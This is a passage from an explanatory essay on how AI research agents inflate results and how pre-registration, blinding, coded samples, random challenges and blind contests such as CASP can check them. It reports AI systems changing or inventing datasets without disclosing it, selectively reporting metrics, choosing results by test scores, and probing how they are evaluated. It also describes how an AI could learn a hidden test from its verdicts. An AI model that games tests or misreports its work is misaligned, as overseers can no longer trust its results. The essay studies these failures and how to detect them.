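They did find that in five of its runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its scores exceeded the limit. It scored 100% in three of those runs. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and said one of the changes was to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of its papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too, which would mislead a reader.

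The instructions may have contributed to this, because the systems were supposed to show an improvement over a reference score that was already the highest an honest method could be expected to reach. A chemist told to beat an impossible target may also be tempted to change the samples. Even so, a reader who sees a score of 100% needs to know that it comes from different data.

The third test checked whether the systems would report only the higher of two scores. Luo and colleagues offered two equally reasonable ways to score a program, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then reversed some test answers so that one score came out lower than the other.

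The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower one. When the colour score came first, it usually reported both. It left out the colour score in three of the ten runs where that score was lower, and in none of the ten where it was higher. That fits selective reporting, but a difference this large could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither requested score in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

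The clearest bias appeared in the last test, which examined how the systems choose which result to keep. Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies from a project and ranked them by their training and validation scores. In the first version, the top-ranked candidate also had the best test score. In the second, they reversed the test scores so that the bottom-ranked candidate had the best one. Each system chose a candidate 200 times in each version.

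| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, normal scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, normal scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

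When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time, which shows that the scores were influencing its choice. This resembles p-hacking, but it comes largely from the software's design. Both systems use a language model to judge candidates, and the developers gave it the test scores along with everything else. They could remove much of the problem by hiding the scores until the choice is final.

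This selection inflates a result more when the test is small. Suppose five programs are equally good and each is right 70% of the time. On a test of 100 examples, the highest scorer would get about 75% through luck alone. On the 10,000 examples in Luo and colleagues' test set, luck would add only about half a percentage point. A heat test with a dozen tubes is much closer in size to the 100-example test.

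These experiments used old models. Luo and colleagues kept each system's default models, but used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of one the developer had withdrawn. The journal version of October 2026 still covers only these two systems. A newer model might follow instructions about datasets and metrics more reliably, so the results on those points may be out of date. The flaw in the selection step could persist in newer models, because even a better model would still see the test scores unless someone changed the software.

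### What an audit can find

Luo and colleagues also tested whether another AI could catch these faults. For each of the four kinds of fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Misuse of metrics and leaks of test data were too rare to supply enough examples, so they added those faults by hand to sound projects. A Gemini model then looked for one named fault at a time.

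With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. When it also had the program and the logs of everything the system had done, it was right 74.0% of the time. The journal version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), added undisclosed changes to datasets as a fifth fault and reported 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the program and logs.

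According to the original figures, if half of all projects have a fault, a clean report based on the paper alone lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 49%. A clean report based on the logs and program as well lowers it to 24%. But this fuller audit also wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If only one project in ten had the fault, about 78% of the projects it flagged would be sound.

From the logs, the enzyme company could learn that the AI had tested six temperatures and reported only one, but probably not that the parent enzyme was stale. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor follows rules written for particular faults and might miss new faults or any that don't appear in the logs and code. An AI that was deliberately biasing its results might also leave things out of any log it wrote itself.

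### Newer agents on open questions

More recently, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for computing. It chose its own experiments, and one of the original paper's authors then graded the result. People therefore set the question and made the final judgement, while the agent controlled nearly everything in between.

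The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them, David Africa, called the methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents tended to start with ambitious claims and give them up for negative ones, which counts against the idea that an AI will always try to defend its first answer. They didn't find that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results more attractive. However, the agents often gave up a claim after testing it on a small dataset that they had made or picked by hand. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

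A hasty negative result can be a false pass too. One of the questions was how to detect when a model's data have started to differ from those it learned from. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. If one in ten candidate signals works, an agent that tries six unrelated candidates has a 53% chance of finding none that do, and its false claim that no useful signals exist then passes the test. A small, insensitive experiment can also miss a signal that does work, which makes it harder to show that something works and easier to conclude that nothing does.

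Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't seem specific to one model.

### When people choose the measure

AI systems doing research have done much better when someone else set the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents looked for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of language models. They worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed the training methods and data, while public benchmarks measured whether the behaviour had become rarer and the model had kept its other abilities.

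The best methods significantly reduced the targeted problems. They also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks, like a separate checker for Sakana AI's CUDA programs, make it less likely that the search merely exploited quirks in the original benchmarks.

The best agent methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison may favor the agents, since it uses their best work, while each person had one attempt of at most eight hours. The result still supports letting an AI search for an answer when people have a good test for it. It gives much less reason to let the AI design the test, because the agents in this study didn't have to do that.

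The title's restriction to "well-characterized" failures therefore matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe has no such measure, and that both people and AI agents will find it hard to judge. Even if no AI tries to sabotage the work, the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. This is an argument about future research, not a measurement, but the undisclosed datasets in Luo and colleagues' study show on a small scale how it could happen.

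### What automated reviewers are good for

If people can't judge all the research that AI systems produce, developers may want an AI to judge it too. Lu and colleagues say that their Automated Reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. They compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a major conference, and took the figures for human reviewers from a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers.

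| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a reviewer accepts the papers it should accept and how often it rejects the papers it should reject. The 2025 papers are the fairest test, because the Automated Reviewer's model can't have seen the decisions during training. On those papers, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human reviewers, but it accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, while the humans rejected many papers that the other committee accepted.

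The second kind of mistake, approving a poor paper, is worse for anyone worried about false claims. If a conference accepts 32% of papers, a paper that the Automated Reviewer approves has a 43% chance of being among them, compared with 57% for a paper approved by human reviewers. A stricter pass mark might bring the Automated Reviewer closer to the human figure. With the current mark, a system that wrote four poor papers and kept any that the reviewer approved would have about a 95% chance of keeping at least one, if the reviewer's mistakes were independent.

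Agreement with a conference's decisions is also a modest standard. The human committees in 2021 disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and conference reviewers don't usually check every technical detail. Lu and colleagues therefore showed that the Automated Reviewer can predict acceptance to some extent, but they didn't show that it can determine whether a finding is true. It also reads only the finished paper. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the finished paper alone was almost useless for finding hidden faults, so the Automated Reviewer has little chance of noticing if the system has replaced the dataset without reporting it.

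Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist produces better papers with newer models and more computing power, but the Automated Reviewer scored those papers. Some of the improvement could come from better writing rather than sounder experiments. A reviewer built on a similar model may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the paper.

The reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents was much harsher. This separate agent saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, including that the failure of six hand-designed signals didn't rule out others. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it recognises good work or just rejects everything.

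The agents made poor use of this criticism. They usually responded to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and their final reports cited the approval of a more lenient outside tool. In at least one case, however, an agent responded to a harsh first review by running the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned its paper's main claim.

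## Fixing the test beforehand and hiding it from the answerer

An automated reviewer sees a study only after the answerer has made its choices. The enzyme company could act earlier by writing down the heat test before anyone runs it (commitment), so that no one can change the design once the readings arrive. It could also keep parts of the test secret from the AI (concealment), so that the AI can't fit its answer to them.

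Suppose the chemists announce that they will heat both enzymes to 60 °C for ten minutes, and they follow that plan exactly. An AI that knows the plan can search for a mutation that keeps the enzyme stable at 60 °C but not at 65 °C, and nothing will be wrong with the analysis. If the chemists instead hide the temperature but wait until later to decide how to treat odd readings, the AI can't tailor the mutation to the test, but whoever analyses the readings can still exclude tubes with inconvenient results.

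Neither fixing a weak test beforehand nor hiding it from the answerer makes it strong. A pass in the chemists' weak heat test raised the probability of a claim only from 0.30 to 0.34, and it would have raised it no further if they had published the plan a year ahead and followed it exactly. Committing to a plan can stop the false-pass rate from rising above what the design allows, but it also commits the chemists to any bad control in the plan, such as the old batch of parent enzyme from the freezer.

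### Pre-registration and registered reports

Researchers usually pre-register a study by posting the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis on a public website that records the date. In a registered report, a journal also sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data, and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the neuroscience journal *Cortex* became the first to accept such reports in 2013.

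Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis in each was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because many registered reports repeat earlier studies, and because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Still, a gap of 52 percentage points is hard to explain without some selection in the ordinary literature.

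Pre-registration alone seems to help much less. Among 193 pre-registered psychology studies without prior review, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies with no registration. The pre-registered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants instead of 116), which should have helped them detect more real effects and so could hide some reduction in false positives. Still, much of the benefit of registered reports seems to come from the reviewers and the promise to publish. For the enzyme company the reviewers matter most, since an outsider who reads the plan in time can ask how old the parent batch is.

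Many researchers also don't follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 pre-registered studies from *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two studies matched their plans, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 had at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose. In 13 studies such a change affected the statistical analysis, and in 12 it affected the rules for excluding data. The Transmitter similarly reports that 15 of 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain fully followed their registrations. Peter Clayson, who led that analysis, attributes this to busy researchers who think small changes don't matter, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how much the changes affect the results.

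Some plans are so vague that researchers can hardly violate them. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, which covers 300 studies, found that plans often lacked methodological details. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics and concluded that registrations frequently left researchers free to do much as they liked. In the working paper by Brodeur and Cook, registered studies as a group looked no less p-hacked than unregistered ones, but those with a complete analysis plan did look less p-hacked.

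An AI can make it easier to write a complete plan. Before the experiment, the company could have the AI write the analysis as a program, have a chemist check it on invented readings, and then lock the program. When the real readings arrive, the program returns a pass or a fail. This removes the vagueness, though the chemists still need a policy for problems such as a heater breaking halfway through the experiment.

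### Does a plan help anyone judge a test?

The psychologist Mark Rubin thinks advocates of pre-registration have overstated its benefits. In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, Rubin (2025) disputes the claim that a registered plan lets outsiders see how severe a test was, with one argument about Popper's idea of severity and another about Mayo's.

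Popper measured severity as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. For a pass in the chemists' weak test, this ratio is the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that any claim does, 0.95 ÷ 0.845, or 1.12. For the strong test it is 0.95 ÷ 0.32, or 2.97. Neither calculation uses the date of the plan. On Rubin's reading of Popper, if a researcher ran twenty tests and invented the hypothesis afterwards, that is a fact about the researcher's private history. Other scientists can judge the published test by asking whether the result was surprising and whether a serious rival theory predicted something else.

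Mayo, whom Rubin quotes, answers that someone who cherry-picks isn't sincerely looking for flaws, and that Popper's approach relies on people's own biased judgement to detect cherry-picking. Rubin replies that criticism is collective, so it is enough for different scientists to have different biases.

That reply does little to help a company whose only expert on the mutation is the AI that proposed it. The ratio also stays the same only if "the evidence" means the test result by itself. If the AI runs twenty independent tests of a false claim, each with a 5% chance of passing, and shows the company only one pass, the chance that it will have a pass to show is 64%. If "the evidence" means what the company was shown, the calculation must include the hidden tests, and a record of the plan helps to reveal them.

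Rubin's argument about Mayo's severity is harder to dismiss. He accepts that, on her account, a registered plan helps if researchers treat it as fixed, but advocates of registration call it "a plan, not a prison". Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, and switches to Welch's version when the two groups turn out to have unequal spread. The switch is sensible, but a procedure that allows it contains two tests, so its false-positive rate can exceed 5%. The true rate is unknown because nobody can list every surprise that would justify a change. Rubin collects surveys from five fields, which suggest that about three-quarters of registered studies deviate from their plan at least once.

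The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that other researchers can assess a deviation by asking which other analyses were defensible and what results they would have given. Rubin objects that this covers only the data at hand, while Mayo's error rates describe what the procedure would do over many repetitions.

He is right about that, but an unknown error rate can still have an upper limit. If a researcher could have switched between only two analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the combined rate is at most 10%. When Simmons and colleagues simulated four such freedoms together, the rate was 61%. The chemists can also write foreseeable switches into the plan, or use Welch's test every time. Rubin himself says that fixed plans suit industrial quality control, where people understand their tests well. A routine heat assay is closer to that than to a new theory in psychology.

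### Blind analysis

Physicists are tempted to stop looking for mistakes once they get the number they expected, so results drift towards the expected value even if each correction is honest. In a blind analysis, the analysts can't see the final answer until they have finished deciding how to analyze the data. For example, they might add a secret number to the result and subtract it only at the end.

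The analysts in the 2011 OPERA experiment hid the result from themselves until their analysis was final. They were timing neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on a 730-kilometre trip from CERN near Geneva to a detector in Italy. They deliberately used out-of-date values for the delays in their equipment, which made the travel time wrong by almost a microsecond, so they could not work out the neutrinos' real speed. When they put in the current delays at the end, the neutrinos appeared to have arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have.

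Nobody had tuned the analysis to get that answer. Months later the team traced the error mainly to a badly connected optical fibre, which had shifted the timing no matter how the analysts handled the data. A stale batch of parent enzyme would also go undetected in a blind analysis.

The enzyme company could use blinding to stop the AI from discarding tubes in its own favour. A chemist could label the two groups "A" and "B" and add the same secret number, between −30 and +30 percentage points, to every reading in one of them. The AI could still spot a tube that was out of line with the rest of its group, but it couldn't tell whether removing that tube would help its claim. The labels alone wouldn't be enough, because the AI claims that the mutant is tougher and would guess that the group with the higher readings is the mutant.

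### Registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet

Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet. This is a problem when researchers use a language model to measure something, for example by sorting thousands of documents. They can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon, pick the one that gives the result they want, and register it the next day as if they had never run it.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers develop their method on current models, then register the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then have to use the first eligible model that any company releases after registration, so they can't tune their prompts to it beforehand.

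They tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The true answer was presumably none, because chatbots weren't yet widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries to decide on which of two consecutive days the person had eaten fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have had fewer calories about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

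| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026. The next eligible model was Grok 4.20, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. In a hypothetical case where a cheater registers whichever combination has worked best so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed. Real effects that the team planted in the diary data held up after a change of model about as well as after a second measurement with the same model.

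The diary figures need careful reading because 53 out of 100 is a low threshold. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would take 59, which only two of the 44 hacks reached. Across all the models and combinations that gave usable answers, 44 of 184 (24%) passed the threshold. After a hack on one model, the same combination passed on the next 27% of the time. A hack on the current model therefore barely predicts one on the next, as the method requires. But a cheat's chance of success still falls only to about one in four, far above the usual 5%.

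Waiting for a newer model without registering wouldn't achieve the same thing. On four of the six models released after the registration, at least one combination produced a hack, so a researcher free to search would often have found one. The wait for the next eligible model is short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

This combines commitment and concealment, because the researcher fixes the method and can't see the instrument. Organisers of CASP, a protein shape prediction contest, get a similar effect by using unpublished shapes. Combining the two this way helps the enzyme company only where a language model does the measuring, such as reading images of an assay.

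### Coded samples and the lady tasting tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the classic hidden test in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. She knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four where the milk went in first.

If she can't taste any difference, every set of four cups is equally likely to be right. The number of sets is

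(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

so she has a one in 70 chance (1.4%) of getting them all right by luck. Allowing one mistake would ruin the test. There are 16 ways to pick three correct cups and one wrong one, so a guesser would pass 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time.

The chemists can copy this directly. One of them fills eight identical tubes, four with parent enzyme and four with mutant, labels them with random codes and keeps the key. This chemist doesn't need an opinion about how the protein folds. Someone else heats the tubes and measures their enzyme activity, and the AI has to name the four mutants from the readings. If the mutation does nothing and the tubes are otherwise alike, the AI has a one in 70 chance of passing. If 80% of true claims pass and 30% of the AI's claims are true, a claim that passes has a 96% probability of being true.

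The tubes must still be otherwise alike. If the milk-first cups were always cooler, the lady could pass the test by touch. If all the parent enzyme came from the freezer, the AI would name the mutants correctly every time, because the random codes hide which tube is which but the parent enzyme would still be less fresh than the mutants.

Planted controls, which are samples whose correct result the chemists know and the AI doesn't, can catch this. Suppose the chemists make a fresh batch of the parent enzyme, label it as one more candidate mutant, and compare it with the freezer batch as usual. It should show no advantage. If it passes as a heat-resistant mutant, something is wrong with the comparison, and the chemists learn this even if nobody had thought about storage. They should also plant an enzyme that they know survives heat, because a test that fails every sample would otherwise look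 strict.

Planted controls also let the company measure its false-pass rate, the number it most lacks. If the true rate is 50%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five independent controls with no real advantage will pass and expose the problem. Showing that the rate is low takes many more controls. The company would need 59, with none passing, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

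### Random challenges

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson worked out a hidden test that lets a person check a claim far too hard for them to work out themselves. The test concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. With 100 dots there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible relabellings, so a person can't try them all to confirm that two graphs are not isomorphic.

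Suppose a powerful machine claims that they are different. The person can test it like this.

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Relabel its dots at random and show the machine the result.
3. Ask which of the two graphs it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the machine can work out the answer every time. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so however intelligent the machine is, it will be right only half the time. Its chance of passing *k* rounds is then 2⁻ᵏ, about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20. The machine can know the entire procedure in advance, because only the coin tosses have to stay secret.

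In a laboratory version, the chemists would toss a coin for each tube to decide whether to fill it with the parent enzyme or the mutant, heat it, and ask the AI which enzyme the tube holds. For the mathematical argument to apply, random handling has to remove every clue except the one the claim is about. Relabelling does that perfectly for graphs, but enzymes also differ in age, purity and colour, and the AI may use any of these to tell them apart.

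The rounds also have to be independent. If twenty tubes are filled from the same two flasks, the AI has twenty chances to exploit one difference between the flasks, so the chemists would have to prepare fresh batches of the enzymes several times. Success also has to mean that the claim is true, so the readings should show what share of its activity each enzyme keeps, not how fast it works.

Measurements are also noisy, so the AI will sometimes name a tube wrongly even when its claim is true. If it names 90% of tubes correctly when its claim is true, it will get all 20 right only 12% of the time. The chemists could accept 16 or more correct answers, which would pass 96% of true claims and 0.6% of pure guesses. But if a faint difference in colour lets the AI name 75% of the tubes correctly, a false claim will pass 41% of the time. In the graph test, no such clue can exist when the claim is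 false.

Chemists can also choose the experiments at random. If the AI claims that its mutation helps under a wide range of conditions, they can list 100 combinations of temperature, acidity and heating time, and draw ten after the AI has committed to its answer. If each experiment gives a clear result, a claim that is false for 20 of the 100 combinations has about a 90% chance of failing at least one of the ten experiments. The chance drops to about 42% if the claim is false for only five. The AI shouldn't write the list alone, since it could leave out the conditions under which its claim fails.

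### What secrecy costs

Whoever writes that list has to know which conditions matter. A chemist who doesn't understand why the mutation should work may fill it with conditions that make no difference, and drawing at random from a bad list gives a bad test. The AI might know, but asking it reveals part of the test to it. A reasonable compromise is to ask the AI for many more conditions than the chemists will use, add some from people who don't share its theory, and then draw from the combined list in secret. This is less efficient, because some tubes will be used on conditions that could never have exposed a mistake.

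Hidden tests can also leak to the answerer, for example when file names or the order of the samples give away the key to the coded tubes. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues reran noticed a wrong sample size in their instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were being scored.

If the chemists reuse a hidden test, the AI can gradually work it out from the results. Suppose they always heat to the same hidden temperature, one of ten possibilities, and tell the AI only whether each claim passed. Each verdict gives the AI at most one bit of information, and identifying one of ten temperatures takes about 3.3 bits. An AI that chose its mutants cleverly could therefore learn the temperature from as few as four verdicts, and sooner if it saw the full readings. The chemists can avoid this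 by picking a new temperature at random for every claim, but the results are then harder to compare across mutants.

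## Blind prediction contests

A hidden test becomes less useful as the answerer learns from the verdicts, so the chemists would need a steady supply of new questions whose answers nobody can look up. Protein researchers have organised such a supply since 1994 through the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years in which groups predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its building blocks. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that even careful tests of that kind risk biasing the predictions towards the known results.

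### How CASP works

At each step, the predictor loses a choice that could have helped a false answer pass.

1. Laboratories that are about to publish a structure tell the organisers beforehand. For CASP16, held in 2024, 56 groups from 15 countries offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. Predictors don't choose the questions, so they can't favour the kinds of protein that suit their method.
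2. The organisers release the sequence and keep the structure back. Predictors can't adjust their method until it gives the right answer.
3. Each group submits up to five models of the structure by a deadline and marks one as its first choice. After that, it can't revise them.
4. The organisers run well-known programs on some of the same targets for comparison, so predictors don't choose the control.
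5. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structure, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes them as working blind. Predictors lose the success criterion, the analysis and the judging. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026), assessors can't compete in the part they judge, and competitors must not contact them directly.
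6. CASP publishes every prediction and score, so a group can't hide its failures.

The fourth step made a visible difference in CASP16, where groups predicted how drug-like molecules sit in a protein. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every group that took part. AutoDock Vina, an older program, did much worse. A group that chose its own control could have compared itself only with AutoDock Vina and announced a large improvement.

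The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can, and counts how many building blocks end up near their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of building blocks within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. One loose end in the wrong place lowers a good model's score by only a few points, whereas it could dominate an average of the squared errors.

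Predictors still have some freedom. In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) ranked groups by adding up how many standard deviations they were above average on each target. They used the best of each group's five models and counted any below-average result as zero. Suppose one group is half a standard deviation above average on all ten targets, and another is two above on three targets and one below on the other seven. The first gets 5 points and the second gets 6, although the second is worse on average. A company that can't tell which three predictions are good would be better off with the first group.

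The same issue arose with protein complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the leading groups had a smaller advantage when only each group's first-choice prediction counted. The contest also relies partly on the groups' honesty. Kretsch and colleagues excluded one group's predictions for one target from the rankings because the group had told them it had experimental data.

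### What CASP established

From 2006 to 2016, the best group's median GDT_TS on the hardest proteins stayed at roughly 40 or below. DeepMind's program AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all targets. Although DeepMind had good reason to want a high score, it made none of the choices that could have falsely produced one.

CASP16 showed how far this success extended.

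| Prediction task in CASP16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Close to experimental accuracy for most, weaker for very large ones |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups highly accurate on slightly more than half |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on 3 of 8, even for the standout group |
| RNA | No natural RNA of a new shape scored above 0.8 out of 1 |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Accurate structures of previously unknown shapes for 1 of 10 |
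| How strongly drug-like molecules bind | Rank correlation of 0.42 |

A rank correlation of 0.42 means that the predictions put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions didn't improve in a second round, when the organisers gave participants the experimental structures. Knowing a protein's shape therefore isn't enough to predict how it behaves, and a good CASP score would be weak evidence that an AI can tell which mutants withstand heat.

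Scores for single proteins barely rose between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is because the predictions now match experiments to within about the experimental uncertainty. For three targets in CASP16, an assessor used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to the experimental structures.

CASP16 also gives some support to the idea that an answerer's own confidence ratings are the best guide to where its answer is weak. Groups had to pick the most accurate of thousands of models of each protein. On 24 targets where the choice mattered, the models picked using AlphaFold 2's own confidence ratings were typically about 0.02 less accurate than the best model available, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. This is a reason to use an answerer's confidence ratings, provided that someone else has checked them against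 results, as the assessors did here.

CASP17 ended with a conference in Rome around the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The information comes from the supercomputer center itself and includes no scores. Immune complexes include antibodies attached to their targets, which most methods failed to predict in 2024. Without scores, the first place could mean that the team has largely solved this problem or only that the other teams did worse.

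### A claim that the contest corrected

Before CASP16, there had been claims that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, had also solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures. CASP16 tested this on 42 targets, with 65 groups taking part. The three best groups all relied on human experts, and the leading one combined deep learning with older, physics-based methods. CASP concluded that deep-learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and that both failed badly when no related structure was known. Kretsch and colleagues found no notable improvement over earlier blind tests after accounting for which related structures were available.

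Results probably looked better on tests that researchers set themselves because relatively few RNA structures are public. A researcher who sets some aside for testing can easily include close relatives of structures in the training data, and a program can then do well by copying the training structures. Kretsch and colleagues note that the field has since adopted stricter ways of separating test structures from training data.

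The choice of score also mattered. *trRosettaRNA* describes a deep-learning program that came ninth of 42 groups in the RNA part of CASP15, held in 2022. Its developers point out that it would have come fifth if the ranking had used only one measure of distance error, which they had mainly trained it to reduce. Among automatic entries, it would have moved from second to first. Both rankings are accurate, but developers testing their own program would naturally have reported the one based on distance error.

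OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* makes claims that nobody has tested in a blind prediction contest. OpenAI reports that its latest models match or beat specialised programs on most of its computational tests, and it names predicting a complete protein structure as a weakness. It also reports laboratory evidence that proteins its model designed attached to five targets. These claims may well be right, but because OpenAI ran the computational tests itself, the claims deserve less weight than a CASP result.

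### Drug-like molecules and mathematical proofs

CASP depends on laboratories that would have worked out the structures anyway, but CACHE, a series of contests for finding drug-like molecules, has to run experiments to get its answers. In the first contest, 23 teams each chose up to 100 molecules they expected to attach to part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Nobody had published a molecule that attached there. The organisers then bought and tested the molecules.

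Of 1,955 molecules, 73 (3.7%) appeared to attach in the first laboratory test. The teams then suggested similar molecules, and the organisers checked the results with a second test based on a different principle. Only seven families of molecules passed both tests, and all of them attached weakly. If the teams had chosen the tests and stopped after the first one, many more of them could have claimed success.

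This is close to what the enzyme company needs, since the AI would choose the mutants and someone else would choose the assay. But CACHE tests only the molecules that teams recommend. This positive test strategy can show how many recommendations are wrong, but not how many good molecules the teams missed. The company could fix this by adding some randomly chosen mutants and asking the AI to predict how much activity each enzyme, including the parent, will keep. If the AI predicted 40% for the parent and the stale batch kept only 20%, the chemists would have a reason to investigate the batch before comparing it with anything.

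First Proof tried something similar in mathematics. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research with encrypted proofs, and released the key about a week later. The encryption hid the proofs from the AI systems and stopped the mathematicians from changing them after publication.

It didn't remove the need for a judge, because a correct proof can look nothing like the one in the file. OpenAI first believed that six of its model's ten attempts were probably right, then withdrew one after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. For some problems, people at OpenAI had also picked the best of several attempts. Experts credited Google DeepMind's system Aletheia with six solutions by majority verdict, though they disagreed about one. These systems date from early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about newer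 ones, but a field without a mechanical score like GDT_TS will probably have the same trouble with judging.

### When a contest can't decide

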